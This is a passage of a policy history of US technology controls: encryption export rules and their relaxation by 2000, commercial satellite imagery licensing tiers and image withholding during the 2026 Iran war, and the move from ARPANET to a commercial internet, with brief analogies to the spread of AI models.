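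On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of export controls on commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In an accompanying memorandum (Clinton 1996, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), he cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the economy. But the new rules kept many of the old powers. In the order (Clinton 1996, in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*), he determined that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He excused the Commerce Department from its usual duty to consider foreign availability and gave the Justice Department a vote on licences.

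The new rules also let firms export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they promised to develop or sell products with "key recovery", the new name for escrow. Firms had to submit a business plan and meet its milestones to renew their permission every six months. They could export products that already had key recovery regardless of key length.

This bargain needed other countries to cooperate, because foreign customers could otherwise turn to suppliers elsewhere that sold encryption without a spare key. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key recovery. The European Commission rejected it, saying it would threaten privacy and growth and probably not work. A group of leading cryptographers also warned that storing millions of keys would make everyone's encryption less secure and more expensive.

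### From 56 bits to any length

In September 1998, two months after EFF broke DES, the administration stopped requiring firms to promise key recovery in return for permission to export 56-bit products. It also let firms sell stronger products to insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online merchants. The Commerce Department published the new rules on 31 December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999).

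Meanwhile, the United States was negotiating over encryption with other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The arrangement had replaced COCOM, which dissolved in 1994. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that it has more varied members than COCOM, including Russia, and names no target countries. Members agree on lists of goods to control, but each decides how to apply them, and none can veto another's sale.

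In December 1998 the 33 members agreed to free mass-market products with keys up to 64 bits, along with many 56-bit products and 512-bit "key management" products. The 512-bit keys are public keys, which are much weaker than ordinary keys of the same length because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every possibility. Members had to review exports of mass-market products with keys above 64 bits under their own national rules. The new terms were looser for weak products but tighter for strong mass-market software, which the arrangement had not previously restricted. A government could still approve exports of strong software if it wanted its firms to sell it.

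The United States soon dropped the distinction. On 16 September 1999 it announced that firms could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. Kehl and colleagues write that the decision surprised many campaigners. They quote a *New York Times* report that the White House had acted despite pressure from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

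The Bureau of Export Administration published the detailed rules, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), on 14 January 2000, after companies and privacy groups criticised a draft. Firms could sell retail products, such as software available in shops, to foreign governments as well as private customers, but they still needed a licence to sell governments other strong products. A firm could begin exporting to private customers 30 days after officials received a complete request for review, unless they objected. Programmers could put freely available source code online without review if they told the government where to find it.

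In October 2000 the government removed the 30-day wait and the need for special licences for government customers in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

### The free-speech challenge

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to post its source code online so that other researchers could comment on it, but the government told him that this would be an export and needed a licence. He sued on free speech grounds, because courts almost never review export decisions but do hear constitutional claims. The case is generally known as *Bernstein v. United States*.

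Bernstein's lawyers argued that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. If so, a licence requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials block speech in advance, and American courts very rarely accept these. The government replied that it was regulating what the software could do, whatever ideas it expressed.

A federal court in California sided with Bernstein, and an appeal court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), an analysis by practising lawyers, reports that Judge Betty Fletcher held that the code's function could not be separated from its expression. People write source code for other people to read, and a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. She added that if words lost free-speech protection because they could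 control a machine, ordinary speech would lose it once computers responded to voice commands.

The majority also found that the licensing system lacked the safeguards that a prior restraint needs. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, faced no firm deadlines, and did not have to defend their refusals in court. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because most people use encryption code to protect their messages, not to express ideas. He thought Bernstein should have challenged the rules only as they applied to him. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested the Supreme Court consider the question.

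The ruling covered only source code and applied only in the western states in that court's territory. On 30 September 1999 the appeal court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the ruling, so it set no binding precedent. In January 2000 the court sent the case back to the original three judges to reconsider under the new export rules. The following month, the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code, as he had asked, but the courts had not settled whether the old controls were lawful.

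Judges elsewhere disagreed with each other. Karn lost in 1996, when a judge in Washington, DC, held that the government was controlling the disk because of what it could do, and that courts should not question the foreign-policy judgement behind the control. An Ohio judge ruled against Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In April 2000 an appeal court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it left open whether national security might justify the controls, which the government had relaxed by then.

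### What did most to end the controls

The courts probably did the least to loosen controls on commercial products. The administration began loosening the rules in 1996, well before the Bernstein appeal, and the 1999 ruling would not have freed finished software. Lawsuits may have done more to loosen controls on source code. The government faced a rehearing in the Bernstein case when it exempted freely available code, and the exemption removed much of Bernstein's complaint. But the published explanation for the exemption mentions only the "open source" approach to developing software, so any link to the case is an inference.

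The evidence for pressure from industry is clearer. The government relaxed the rules in an order that followed commercial demand. It eased sales to banks in 1997, to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in 1998, and to almost everyone else in 2000. As late as August 1999, an official advisory committee complained that recent changes had neglected individuals. In Congress, a bill to loosen the controls had 258 co-sponsors, more than half the House of Representatives. But the House armed services and intelligence committees rewrote it to be much more restrictive. It never became law, and it helped companies mainly through the threat that it might pass.

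The figures for industry's losses are less reliable. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The forecast included slower growth and forgone savings, which are much harder to estimate than lost sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that some companies expected their exports to increase greatly if they could sell stronger products, but these were the companies' own predictions.

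Europe directly influenced the last step. The Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2000) that the October 2000 rules would keep American firms from being disadvantaged after the European Union eased exports among the same 23 countries. In January, the department had already promised to respond if the EU did this. The European change came too late to explain the announcement of September 1999, unless officials were anticipating it. European governments mattered more earlier, when they refused to join the key-recovery system that the American plan depended on.

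There is also good evidence that the controls were failing. In 1997 Trusted Information Systems, a security firm, counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption, and judged their quality comparable to that of American products. Supporters of the controls replied that few people were using these products. That objection had some force, because product counts don't measure use and most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Limiting Microsoft's exports therefore affected far more users than limiting a specialist program would have.

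The controls therefore worked best on people who were not trying to hide anything. Alan Davidson, a lawyer for the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, told Congress that criminals and hostile governments could already get strong encryption, while the ordinary products that law-abiding people used lacked it. But even careful criminals have to communicate with less careful people, so weak mass-market encryption probably still helped the police and intelligence agencies somewhat.

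The controls hurt American firms most when customers could buy stronger encryption elsewhere, so foreign supply and industry's losses were linked. But foreign supply alone did not end the controls. Clinton's 1996 order explicitly excluded it from consideration, and the government held out for almost three more years. By 1999 online commerce was making strong encryption a normal part of software and services, and key recovery had failed. The best explanation is that copying and foreign competition made the controls hard to defend, while pressure from American business determined when the government gave in. Diffie and Susan Landau, whose history Ruohonen and Kimppa summarise, place more weight on longer trends, including the end of the Cold War and globalisation, which help to explain why both pressures grew.

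Controls on strong encryption weakened because they restricted information that people beyond the government's control, such as foreign software firms, could easily reproduce. These firms could copy an existing program or write their own from a published method, so foreign products would have appeared even if no American program had leaked. Either approach took little effort because the information was almost the whole product. Information about hydrogen bombs was also easy to copy. A court temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how the bombs work, but lifted its order after a newspaper printed something similar. Readers still couldn't build a bomb without rare materials and a large industrial effort, whereas someone who typed in a cipher could use it immediately. A trained AI model is similarly easy to copy for anyone who has its weights,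 but developing an equal one from published methods is not easy.

This condition weakens a restriction but may not end it soon. Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, but the government did not announce a broad relaxation of the controls until 1999.

### What remained and what agencies did instead

After 2000, firms still had to submit many products for review, and they still could not export encryption products to the seven barred countries (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria). The easier rules for the 23 favoured countries did not cover code-breaking equipment. Ruohonen and Kimppa report that the United States still had some encryption export controls in 2019, but the more recent trend had been towards further relaxation.

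The police and intelligence agencies turned to other ways of reaching encrypted data, which targeted particular suspects and left everyone else's encryption alone. A 1994 law already required telephone companies to make court-approved wiretaps possible, although they did not have to unscramble messages that customers had encrypted themselves. When the administration announced its new export policy in September 1999, it also proposed a law on how officials could use decryption keys obtained from third parties under court order. The bill would also have authorised money for an FBI centre to help the police deal with encryption.

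Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had been trying to undermine internet security to make spying easier, as Kehl and colleagues recount. That year, Wassenaar members agreed to control intrusion software, tools for breaking into computers. The argument about spare keys returned in 2014, when Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt data by default and the FBI director asked Congress to ensure that investigators could access it.

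### Weak ciphers left in software

Some code for export-grade encryption stayed in use after the rules that had required it ended. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two agree on a cipher that both support, so in the 1990s many programs supported weak ciphers to let export versions connect.

In March 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack that let someone who could interfere with a connection force a vulnerable browser to accept an export-grade 512-bit public key. By then such a key took only hours to break, after which the attacker could steal passwords and other personal data. The weakness affected Android and Apple devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. Two months later another group reported Logjam, which also downgraded connections to export-grade keys.

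Kehl and colleagues blame both weaknesses on the decision to have separate domestic and export encryption. The export rules created the weak ciphers, but software makers and website operators left them switched on for 15 years after the US government stopped requiring them. Kehl and colleagues describe what attackers could have done but do not count any thefts, so the size of the harm is unclear. Americans were also at risk, although the export rules had never prevented them from using strong encryption.

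## Equivalent supply from abroad: commercial satellite imagery

Foreign software firms helped to weaken US controls on encryption, but for years officials refused to treat foreign supply as a reason to grant a licence. With satellite imagery, the government eventually accepted foreign supply as a reason to loosen controls. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has sorted imaging satellites mainly by whether customers can already get similar data from a supplier it does not license. If they can, the department drops almost every limit on the American satellite.

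### What a sharper image shows

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a single shade or colour. The usual measure of a satellite image's sharpness is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. At one metre per pixel, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers an area of about eight pixels.

| Width of a pixel | Pixels covering the car | What an analyst can roughly tell |
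|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8 | There is a vehicle; aircraft on a runway are countable |
| 50 cm | 32 | It is a car and not a lorry |
| 30 cm | 90 | It is a saloon and not a pickup |
| 16 cm | 316 | The windscreen, bonnet and roof are separate shapes |

Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels on a car. Haze, shadows and the camera's angle also affect what an analyst can make out.

The 16 cm images now on sale come from radar, so they don't look like the photograph that the last row describes. The satellite sends out radio pulses and combines the echoes it collects as it moves, which makes its images as sharp as those from a much longer antenna. Radar resolution is roughly how close two reflecting objects can be before they merge into one. Metal edges show up brightly and paint hardly at all. Radar also works at night and through cloud, which makes it hard to hide from.

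### From the 1992 law to the 25 cm limit

When Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992, no private company was operating an imaging satellite, but foreign governments were already selling images. France offered pictures with 10-metre pixels, and Russia had begun to sell much sharper ones from its spy satellites.

In March 1994 President Clinton directed officials applying the law to look favourably on a proposed satellite if its capabilities were available, or planned to be available, on the world market. In return, companies had to accept that the government could limit what they collected or sold when national security required it. Under this policy, Space Imaging launched Ikonos in 1999, the first commercial satellite to take images with 1-metre pixels.

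The government later let companies sell images as fine as 50 cm. GeoEye-1, an American satellite launched in 2008, could take 41 cm images, but its owner had to coarsen them to 50 cm for everyone except the US government and a few approved customers. By 2012 a French company was selling 50 cm images too. In June 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to let DigitalGlobe, a predecessor of today's Vantor, sell images as fine as 25 cm once its next satellite was in service. That satellite's best images were about 31 cm, so the new limit did not restrict them.

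Radar companies waited longer for looser limits. NOAA, the agency that issues the licences, acknowledged in 2020 that it was still limiting American radar satellites to 50 cm resolution while some foreign competitors sold data at 24 cm. SpaceNews reported that Joe Morrison, a vice president at the radar company Umbra, said on social media in 2023 that the agency had long wanted a foreign company to sell a capability before letting American companies match it.

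Under that approach, American firms could at best match the finest imagery sold by foreign companies. If NOAA had raised the radar limit to 24 cm, a foreign company could still have been the first to sell anything finer. NOAA also conceded that its rules had arguably driven some operators to set up abroad. If so, the restriction had helped create the foreign supply that undermined it.

Foreign supply grew quickly in any case. NOAA counted 25 US licences and roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006. By its estimate, other countries launched or planned more than 250 further systems over the next 14 years, and more than 40 countries came to have such satellites.

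### Interrupting images and buying them

Shutter control, the power to interrupt imaging, dates from the 1990s, and the 2020 rules kept it for some companies. If the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decides that an interruption is necessary, the Commerce Department orders it. Companies subject to shutter control must have a contact person whom officials can reach and be able to encrypt the satellite's control links and the affected data with keys of at least 256 bits. During an interruption, they must also give officials immediate access to any part of the system.

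When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, it bought commercial satellite images of the war zone instead of restricting them by order. The Defense Department's mapping agency signed an exclusive contract with Space Imaging for its Ikonos pictures, paying about $1.9 million for the first month, and kept the arrangement for about two months. The deal, which reporters nicknamed "chequebook shutter control", made the company money and let the government avoid a court fight with news organisations over free speech.

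The purchase worked because Ikonos was then the only satellite selling images that sharp. If five companies in five countries had been selling them, the government would have had to outbid every other customer of all five. Shutter control has the same weakness because it binds only American licensees. This weakness became the central argument for the 2020 rule.

### How the 2020 rule works

The Commerce Department's first draft, published in 2019, sorted satellites by the risk they posed to national security. It would have limited radar data to a resolution of 25 cm and banned companies from transmitting such data outside the United States, according to Breaking Defense. Companies protested that the draft's criteria would put almost every commercial satellite in the high-risk group. The department agreed to sort satellites by whether equivalent data were already available, as several of the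 companies and NOAA's advisory committee had suggested.

A company now applies by describing what its satellite can do. NOAA considers the satellite's best capability and ignores the business plan, so a company with a 1-metre camera cannot get easier terms by promising to sell only 5-metre images. The Commerce Department assigns the satellite to a tier within seven days of receiving a complete application. Defense or State can ask for reconsideration, but only through an official of at least assistant secretary rank. Commerce must normally decide on the licence within 60 days and presume that the company will obey the law. It can't refuse a licence on the grounds that the satellite seems dangerous.

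| Tier | Who else supplies such data | Shutter control | Extra temporary conditions | Licences, autumn 2021 | Licences, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing | No | No | 61 | 71 |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | Yes | No | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | Possible | 24 | 23 |

Most cases depend on two definitions. Data are "available" if a non-government customer can readily and consistently get them. They are "substantially the same" if they are a market substitute, considering their sharpness, the colours recorded, how often the satellite returns to a place, and other factors. Data from foreign governments count if the public can get them, so the free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites qualify.

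NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021) compares the best foreign and American systems for each kind of sensor. For ordinary black-and-white images, the American benchmark was a resolution of 25 cm, and the foreign benchmark, set by a South Korean satellite, was 40 cm. India's Cartosat-3 also took 25 cm images, but NOAA left it out because outsiders had very limited access to its data. A government that counted foreign satellites regardless of access would have dropped its limits sooner.

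A satellite can move to a lower-numbered tier, but it can't move back unless its owner asks to change the licence. So if the only foreign company selling a given kind of image goes out of business, American satellites that NOAA had freed from shutter control stay free. NOAA describes the downward move as automatic, but the regulation requires a finding by the Secretary of Commerce, so in practice someone has to notice the foreign product and decide that it is close enough. American companies have a strong reason to point it out, and NOAA invites applicants to submit such evidence.

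Tier 3 works differently because nobody else sells the data. Defense and State have 21 days to propose temporary conditions, such as a cap on sharpness. The Commerce Department then considers whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would reduce it, and whether a milder measure would be enough. This check is limited because Commerce must accept the findings of Defense or State on all these points as final, and can dispute them only through a separate procedure for settling disagreements between departments.

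The time limit constrains Defense and State more. Under the 2020 rules, a condition lapses one year after the government has data good enough to judge the satellite, unless Defense or State shows that the condition is still necessary. The company must get at least 60 days' notice of an extension, and the Secretary of Defense or State must personally make any request to go beyond three years. Under the 2006 rules, a limit stayed until someone rewrote it.

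A separate 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, bars American companies from distributing images of Israel more detailed than those commercial sources already sell. The Commerce Department publishes the resolution limit, which was still 2 metres when the 2020 rule came out.

### What expired in July 2023

The first Tier 3 conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023, and most of them ended. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023), NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions, including all those then in force on X-band radar, the type of radar that produces the sharpest commercial images. For certain imaging modes, the area that companies could not photograph or sell images of shrank to less than 1% of the Earth's surface.

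One per cent of the Earth's surface is about 5 million square kilometres, which is larger than India. A smaller area could still include many military bases, and NOAA did not say which places it meant.

Umbra benefited at once. Its satellites could already produce radar images at 16 cm. Todd Master, its chief operating officer, explained in Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* that the company could sell radar data sharper than 25 cm only to the US government. The sharpness of a radar image varies with the angle between the satellite and the target, so some images came out slightly sharper than the limit, and Umbra had to run a separate system to keep those from other customers.

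The Defense Secretary asked to keep a few conditions and must justify them again every year. The time limit therefore shifted the burden of justification to the government but left it the power to restrict. Still, the Defense Department had insisted on the radar limits in 2020, and three years later it could not or did not want to justify keeping them.

### Images withheld in 2025 and 2026

The US government has since limited access to images in two conflicts without bringing back the old caps. In March 2025 it briefly suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images through a portal it runs and pays for. Because it was the customer, it could do this without using its licensing powers.

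The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, led to a much wider restriction. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, first delayed new images of the Gulf States and nearby conflict zones by four days, then lengthened the delay to two weeks and added Iran. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* quotes a Planet spokesperson saying that no government had required the delays. Vantor also said that no government had required its limits on who could order images of the region.

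On 4 April Planet went further and told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region indefinitely because the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The hold covered images taken since 9 March. Planet said it was acting voluntarily and would release individual images that were mission-critical or in the public interest, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. The Pentagon declined to comment.

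Washington may have asked instead of ordering because it had given up much of its power to issue orders. It cannot issue a shutter-control directive for a Tier 1 satellite, and 71 of the 94 licences were in that tier in early 2023. It may also have found a request easier. Both Planet and Vantor have US government contracts, and Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with open satellite data, told Internazionale (*Se si spengono i satelliti*, 2026) that imagery companies are sensitive to pressure from Washington because the US government is their main customer.

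It is unclear how much the hold protected American troops. Ballinger thinks Iran could still get the images it wanted from Chinese satellites. This is plausible, because NOAA's 2021 comparison lists a Chinese constellation of 23 satellites with a best resolution of 72 cm, which is sharp enough to find aircraft on a base, and an advertised revisit time of four hours. But Chinese companies might not sell to Iran during a war, and delaying American images would at least leave Iran with fewer sources.

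The harm to the public is easier to see. Satellite images had helped show that a strike in the first hours of the war severely damaged a girls' school in Minab, where Iran says 175 people died. They also revealed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the hold seemed to affect what Americans could learn more than it affected the battlefield. She thought it was the first time anyone had restricted images of such a large region.

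In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. But in late November companies were still, or once again, withholding images of the war at Washington's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). In early December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that officials and members of Congress feared Iran was using commercial images to target American military sites.

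European supply was less independent than assumed in NOAA's test. Journalists who lost access to Planet's images turned to free but much coarser images from Europe's Copernicus programme. In October the investigative group Bellingcat found that, since 28 March, some Copernicus images of Gaza, Israel, part of the West Bank and nearby seas had been arriving about 24 hours later than usual. Libnanews' *Imágenes satelitales* (2026) reports that on 5 November the European Commission confirmed restrictions without naming the places. Europe had earlier delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after an American request.

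### Existing supply and forecast supply

The imagery case suggests that a government has little to gain from restricting its own companies once the users it worries about can readily get a close substitute from suppliers it can neither command nor persuade. Cartosat-3 did not meet this condition because few people could get its data, and the European satellites met it only partly in 2026. Chinese satellites probably came closest in Iran's case. Open-weight AI models could in principle be even harder to restrict, since users who have downloaded one no longer depend on the supplier.

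This condition concerns supply that already exists, but governments have also acted on supply they merely expected, and officials have not always distinguished between the two. Clinton's 1994 directive covered foreign capabilities that were available or planned. When the Commerce Department announced the 2020 rule, it similarly referred to data "already planned or available in the market", but the rule itself assigns satellites to Tier 1 only if equivalent data are "already available". Galileo was still an expected competitor when the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, as Europe had not yet launched any of its satellites.

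Waiting until equivalent supply exists is safer, because planned satellites may arrive late or never, and companies that want a licence have an incentive to exaggerate their rivals' plans. But it also prevents a restricted company from ever leading the market. Relying on forecasts avoids that problem, but if a forecast is wrong, the government cannot recall images that a company has already sold.

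The 2020 rule uses both kinds of evidence. Existing foreign supply exempts a satellite from shutter control and any temporary conditions. For a satellite with no competitors, the three-year limit on those conditions replaces a forecast. NOAA reasoned that foreign companies would probably be developing the same capability by then, and that a permanent restriction would only encourage them. Because nobody has to prove this for each satellite, the conditions can end before a foreign equivalent exists. That seems to have happened in 2023, when the Office of Space Commerce described the systems it was releasing from conditions as "unmatched".

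The government was supposed to use those three years to protect itself, for example by learning what the new satellites could see and changing how it hid sensitive activity. The Defense Department's search for a way to jam GPS regionally served a similar purpose, but the military kept the error in GPS until it was satisfied with that substitute. Under the imagery rule, a restriction ends on schedule even if the government's protections are not ready, unless Defense or State can justify an extension.

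## Moving a network from military to civilian control: ARPANET and its successors

The satellite rules loosened for companies that already held licences, whereas the public reached the internet through a civilian successor to ARPANET and the private networks that grew up around it. ARPANET itself, the restricted network that the Defense Department started in 1969, never opened to the public. The department let researchers publish the methods behind it, moved most of its own sites to a separate network, and closed what was left in 1990.

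| Network | Years | Who ran it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | 1969–1990 | Defense Department | People on US government business or research |
| CSNET | From 1981 | Universities, with start-up money from the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Computer scientists without access to ARPANET |
| MILNET | From 1983 | Defense Department | Military users with day-to-day operational needs |
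| NSFNET backbone | 1986–1995 | From 1987 Merit, IBM and MCI, for the NSF | Researchers and educators, with growing exceptions |
| Commercial networks such as PSINet | From the late 1980s | Companies | Anyone who paid |

### Who could use ARPANET

ARPANET was the first long-distance network to use packet switching, which cuts a message into small pieces, sends each by the best route available at that moment, and reassembles them at the other end. Special computers called nodes forwarded the pieces between users' own computers, called hosts. The network had 23 hosts in April 1971 and 111 in March 1977, according to *The building of the Internet* by Hart, Reed and Bar.

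From 1975 the Defense Communications Agency ran ARPANET and limited it to official government business. According to its *ARPANET Information Brochure* (1978), a university or company could connect only if a government agency sponsored it, gave the contract number, and showed that the connection was essential to the sponsor's work and that no adequate commercial service existed. Customers paid about $6,000 a month for each node.

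In 1978 ARPANET had no login of its own, so the people running each host had to keep unauthorised users out. Some users dialled in by telephone, and sponsors had to change the dial-in numbers at least once a year. By 1985 dial-in users needed a personal identity code and password. *ARPANET Information Brochure* (Dennett, Feinler and Perillo, 1985) described the network as "not available for use by the general public". Even authorised users could not advertise or recruit over it.

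The public could buy a similar service from Telenet, a commercial packet-switched network opened by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that built ARPANET's nodes. Telenet opened in 1974, according to *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* (Zakon, 1997), or in 1975, according to Hart and colleagues. Its customers could use packet switching, but they could not reach the researchers and machines on ARPANET.

Anyone could also study the technique. Larry Roberts published ARPANET's design in 1967, before the network existed. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design behind TCP/IP, the set of rules that lets separate networks exchange data. Outsiders could buy ARPANET's protocol handbook from a Commerce Department information service. In 1983 the University of California, Berkeley, released an operating system that included TCP/IP. The Defense Department paid for much of this work and let researchers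 publish it, whereas the NSA had tried to slow research on cryptography. When a civilian agency later wanted its own network, it could use the same rules without the military having to transfer anything.

### Splitting off the military sites

University computer scientists without defence contracts could not join ARPANET, so in 1981 several universities built CSNET, mainly for email. It grew to almost 200 sites. A gateway connected it to ARPANET in 1983, which let its members email ARPANET users without subscribing to ARPANET.

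By then the military depended on ARPANET. *DDN New User Guide* (Dennett, Feinler and colleagues, 1986) reports that the network had grown to more than 300 computers by 1983, many of them doing routine military work, though it was still officially an experiment. Colonel Heidi Heiden, who managed the military's data network, announced in a letter that an operational network called MILNET would start on 4 April (reprinted in Network Information Center, *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23*, 1983). Heiden wrote that separating the two networks would give military hosts the better protection and reliable service they needed, and let ARPANET go back to being a small network for experiments.

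The separation took about a year and a half. Engineers first used software in the nodes to divide the hosts into two groups that could no longer communicate directly. *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (Network Information Center, 1983) scheduled this for 4 October 1983, and a fortieth-anniversary account by the company NetForecast (2023) gives the same date. Computers called mail bridges passed email freely between the two sides but allowed file transfers and remote logins only for approved military hosts. The military finished separating the lines and nodes in September 1984.

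The usual count is 68 nodes moved to MILNET and 45 left on ARPANET. This fits the total of just over 100 in *The ARPANET and the DARPA Internet*, which also gives a forecast that MILNET would pass 250 nodes within a year. Host counts are higher because each node served several hosts.

The split separated people who needed the network to work every day from people who might break it by experimenting. Neither network was meant for secret traffic, and ARPANET did not become civilian. In 1986 Dennett and colleagues still described both networks as unclassified military ones, and the general public was banned from both.

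The separation was also incomplete, because email still crossed between the two sides. In November 1993, when commercial use of the internet was growing fast, the military announced another plan to separate its network from the internet. In a mailing list reply titled *DISA Announces Plans to Separate DDN from the InterNet*, Baker (1993) asked how this plan differed from what the military had done ten years earlier.

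### The NSF's backbone and its loosening rule

In 1985 the NSF hired Dennis Jennings to plan a network linking five supercomputer centres. Living Internet, an online history, credits him with three decisions that shaped what followed: the network would serve researchers generally, connect regional networks to each other, and use TCP/IP. The network began in 1986, and by July 1988 Merit, a Michigan university network organisation, had rebuilt it with IBM and the telephone company MCI, using lines about 27 times as fast as before.

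The faster backbone left little reason to keep ARPANET, whose original lines had run at the older speed. ARPANET formally closed in 1990, according to DARPA (2025), the defence research agency that created it.

Merit enforced the NSF's acceptable use policy by asking each regional network to sign a statement agreeing to it. Elise Gerich, who worked at Merit, described this in a 2021 webinar hosted by the university networking organisation Internet2. If an applicant was clearly commercial, staff also asked whether it would use the network to support research, according to John Curran, a former internet provider employee, in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*.

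Stephen Wolff, who managed NSFNET from 1986, interpreted the policy broadly. In 1989 the commercial email services MCI Mail and CompuServe were connected to the internet, although their customers had no particular link to research. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, a history of the period, Wolff reasoned that researchers benefited if they could write to more of the people they might need to reach. That argument could justify connecting almost anyone. The connection also did more to help MCI's customers receive mail than to help researchers receive it, since about three times as much mail went to MCI Mail as came back. Internet mailing lists were free, while MCI charged its customers to send mail.

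The wording of the NSFNET acceptable use policy changed slightly in 1990, from "scientific research and other scholarly activities" to research and education. Kahin (1990), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, a Harvard workshop report circulated as the technical memo RFC 1192, dates the change to June and treats the two versions as otherwise the same. NSFNET (1990) is dated 3 July and gives examples of acceptable use instead of a complete list.

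The change in wording was small, but Curran recalled that it let providers sign up customers without asking for their research purpose. "Education" covers far more than "scientific research", and Kahin observed that adding education to the plans for a national research network had made it harder to limit who could use the network. However, Curran was writing 25 years later, and he first dated the change to 1991, then corrected himself after finding Kahin's report. His memory of how providers behaved is probably more reliable than his dates.

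The regional networks were already selling connections to companies. CERFnet in California started with 33 academic members and two industrial ones, the defence contractors SAIC and Northrop. SURAnet in the south-east charged universities and companies the same basic price but gave universities a temporary discount. Its founder, Glenn Ricart, told the webinar that the NSF had "kind of forced" this by warning that it would withdraw its funding.

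### The dispute over a commercial backbone

By 1989 the backbone was close to full, and the NSF wanted to upgrade it again. Merit, IBM and MCI proposed a non-profit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), which would supply the faster network to the NSF. A subsidiary called ANS CO+RE would sell space on the same lines to businesses. Wolff agreed in 1990. He expected the private sector to take over eventually, and he feared that if he refused, companies would build a separate commercial internet.

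Other commercial networks objected that ANS now controlled the lines connecting everyone. ANS at first refused to connect their for-profit networks to the part of the backbone that served the NSF, citing the acceptable use policy. It then offered to connect them for a fee based on how much traffic they sent. So PSINet, UUNET and CERFnet set up the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX), where they could pass any kind of traffic to each other without charging by volume. They announced it in March 1991 and had it running by July. ANS and the exchange would not connect to each other, which was the division Wolff had wanted to avoid.

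Congressman Rick Boucher, who chaired the committee overseeing the NSF, asked the agency's inspector general to investigate, and the inspector general found that the NSF had acted too hastily but not corruptly. In 1992 Boucher also sponsored a change to the NSF's governing law, allowing additional uses that would "tend to increase the overall capabilities of the networks" to support research and education. The old policy had required each message to serve research or education itself, but now a company's traffic could qualify if its payments helped to build a bigger network for researchers.

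Wolff distinguished between commercialisation, which meant letting companies use the network, and privatisation, which meant ending the government's role in supplying or subsidising it. After the ANS dispute the NSF moved to privatisation. It published a draft plan for comment in 1992 and settled the plan in May 1993. Under the plan, private companies would carry the traffic and exchange it at four access points, each run under a separate contract so that no company could control them all. The NSF would phase out its support for the regional networks over four years. It closed the backbone on 30 April 1995, keeping only a fast network for research.

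### When commercial traffic became permitted

Sources disagree about when companies could use the internet for business. According to an NSF web page quoted in the mailing-list discussion that Curran joined, the policy changed in March 1991 to allow commercial traffic. Living Internet gives the same month but describes the change as admitting only the research arms of for-profit firms. The June 1992 policy had the same limit, under which a firm could not send invoices or take orders. Zakon reports that the three companies formed CIX after the NSF lifted its restrictions on commercial use, but this is hard to reconcile with the 1992 policy, which still allowed only research and education.

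People disagree partly because they mean different networks. Companies could always send commercial traffic on the private networks, and from July 1991 the members of CIX could exchange it with each other without using the NSF's backbone. On that backbone, providers stopped asking customers about their purpose in about 1990 or 1991, but purely commercial networks still could not generally send traffic across it. Curran recalled that disputes over such traffic continued until the move to commercial backbones in 1994. The 1992 law authorized the NSF to admit much more of it, but the restriction did not fully end until the backbone was shut down.

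March 1991 is therefore a reasonable date for when commercial use began to be tolerated, but a poor one for when the restriction ended. The surviving policies give no single date for general permission on the backbone.

### Rationing a subsidy

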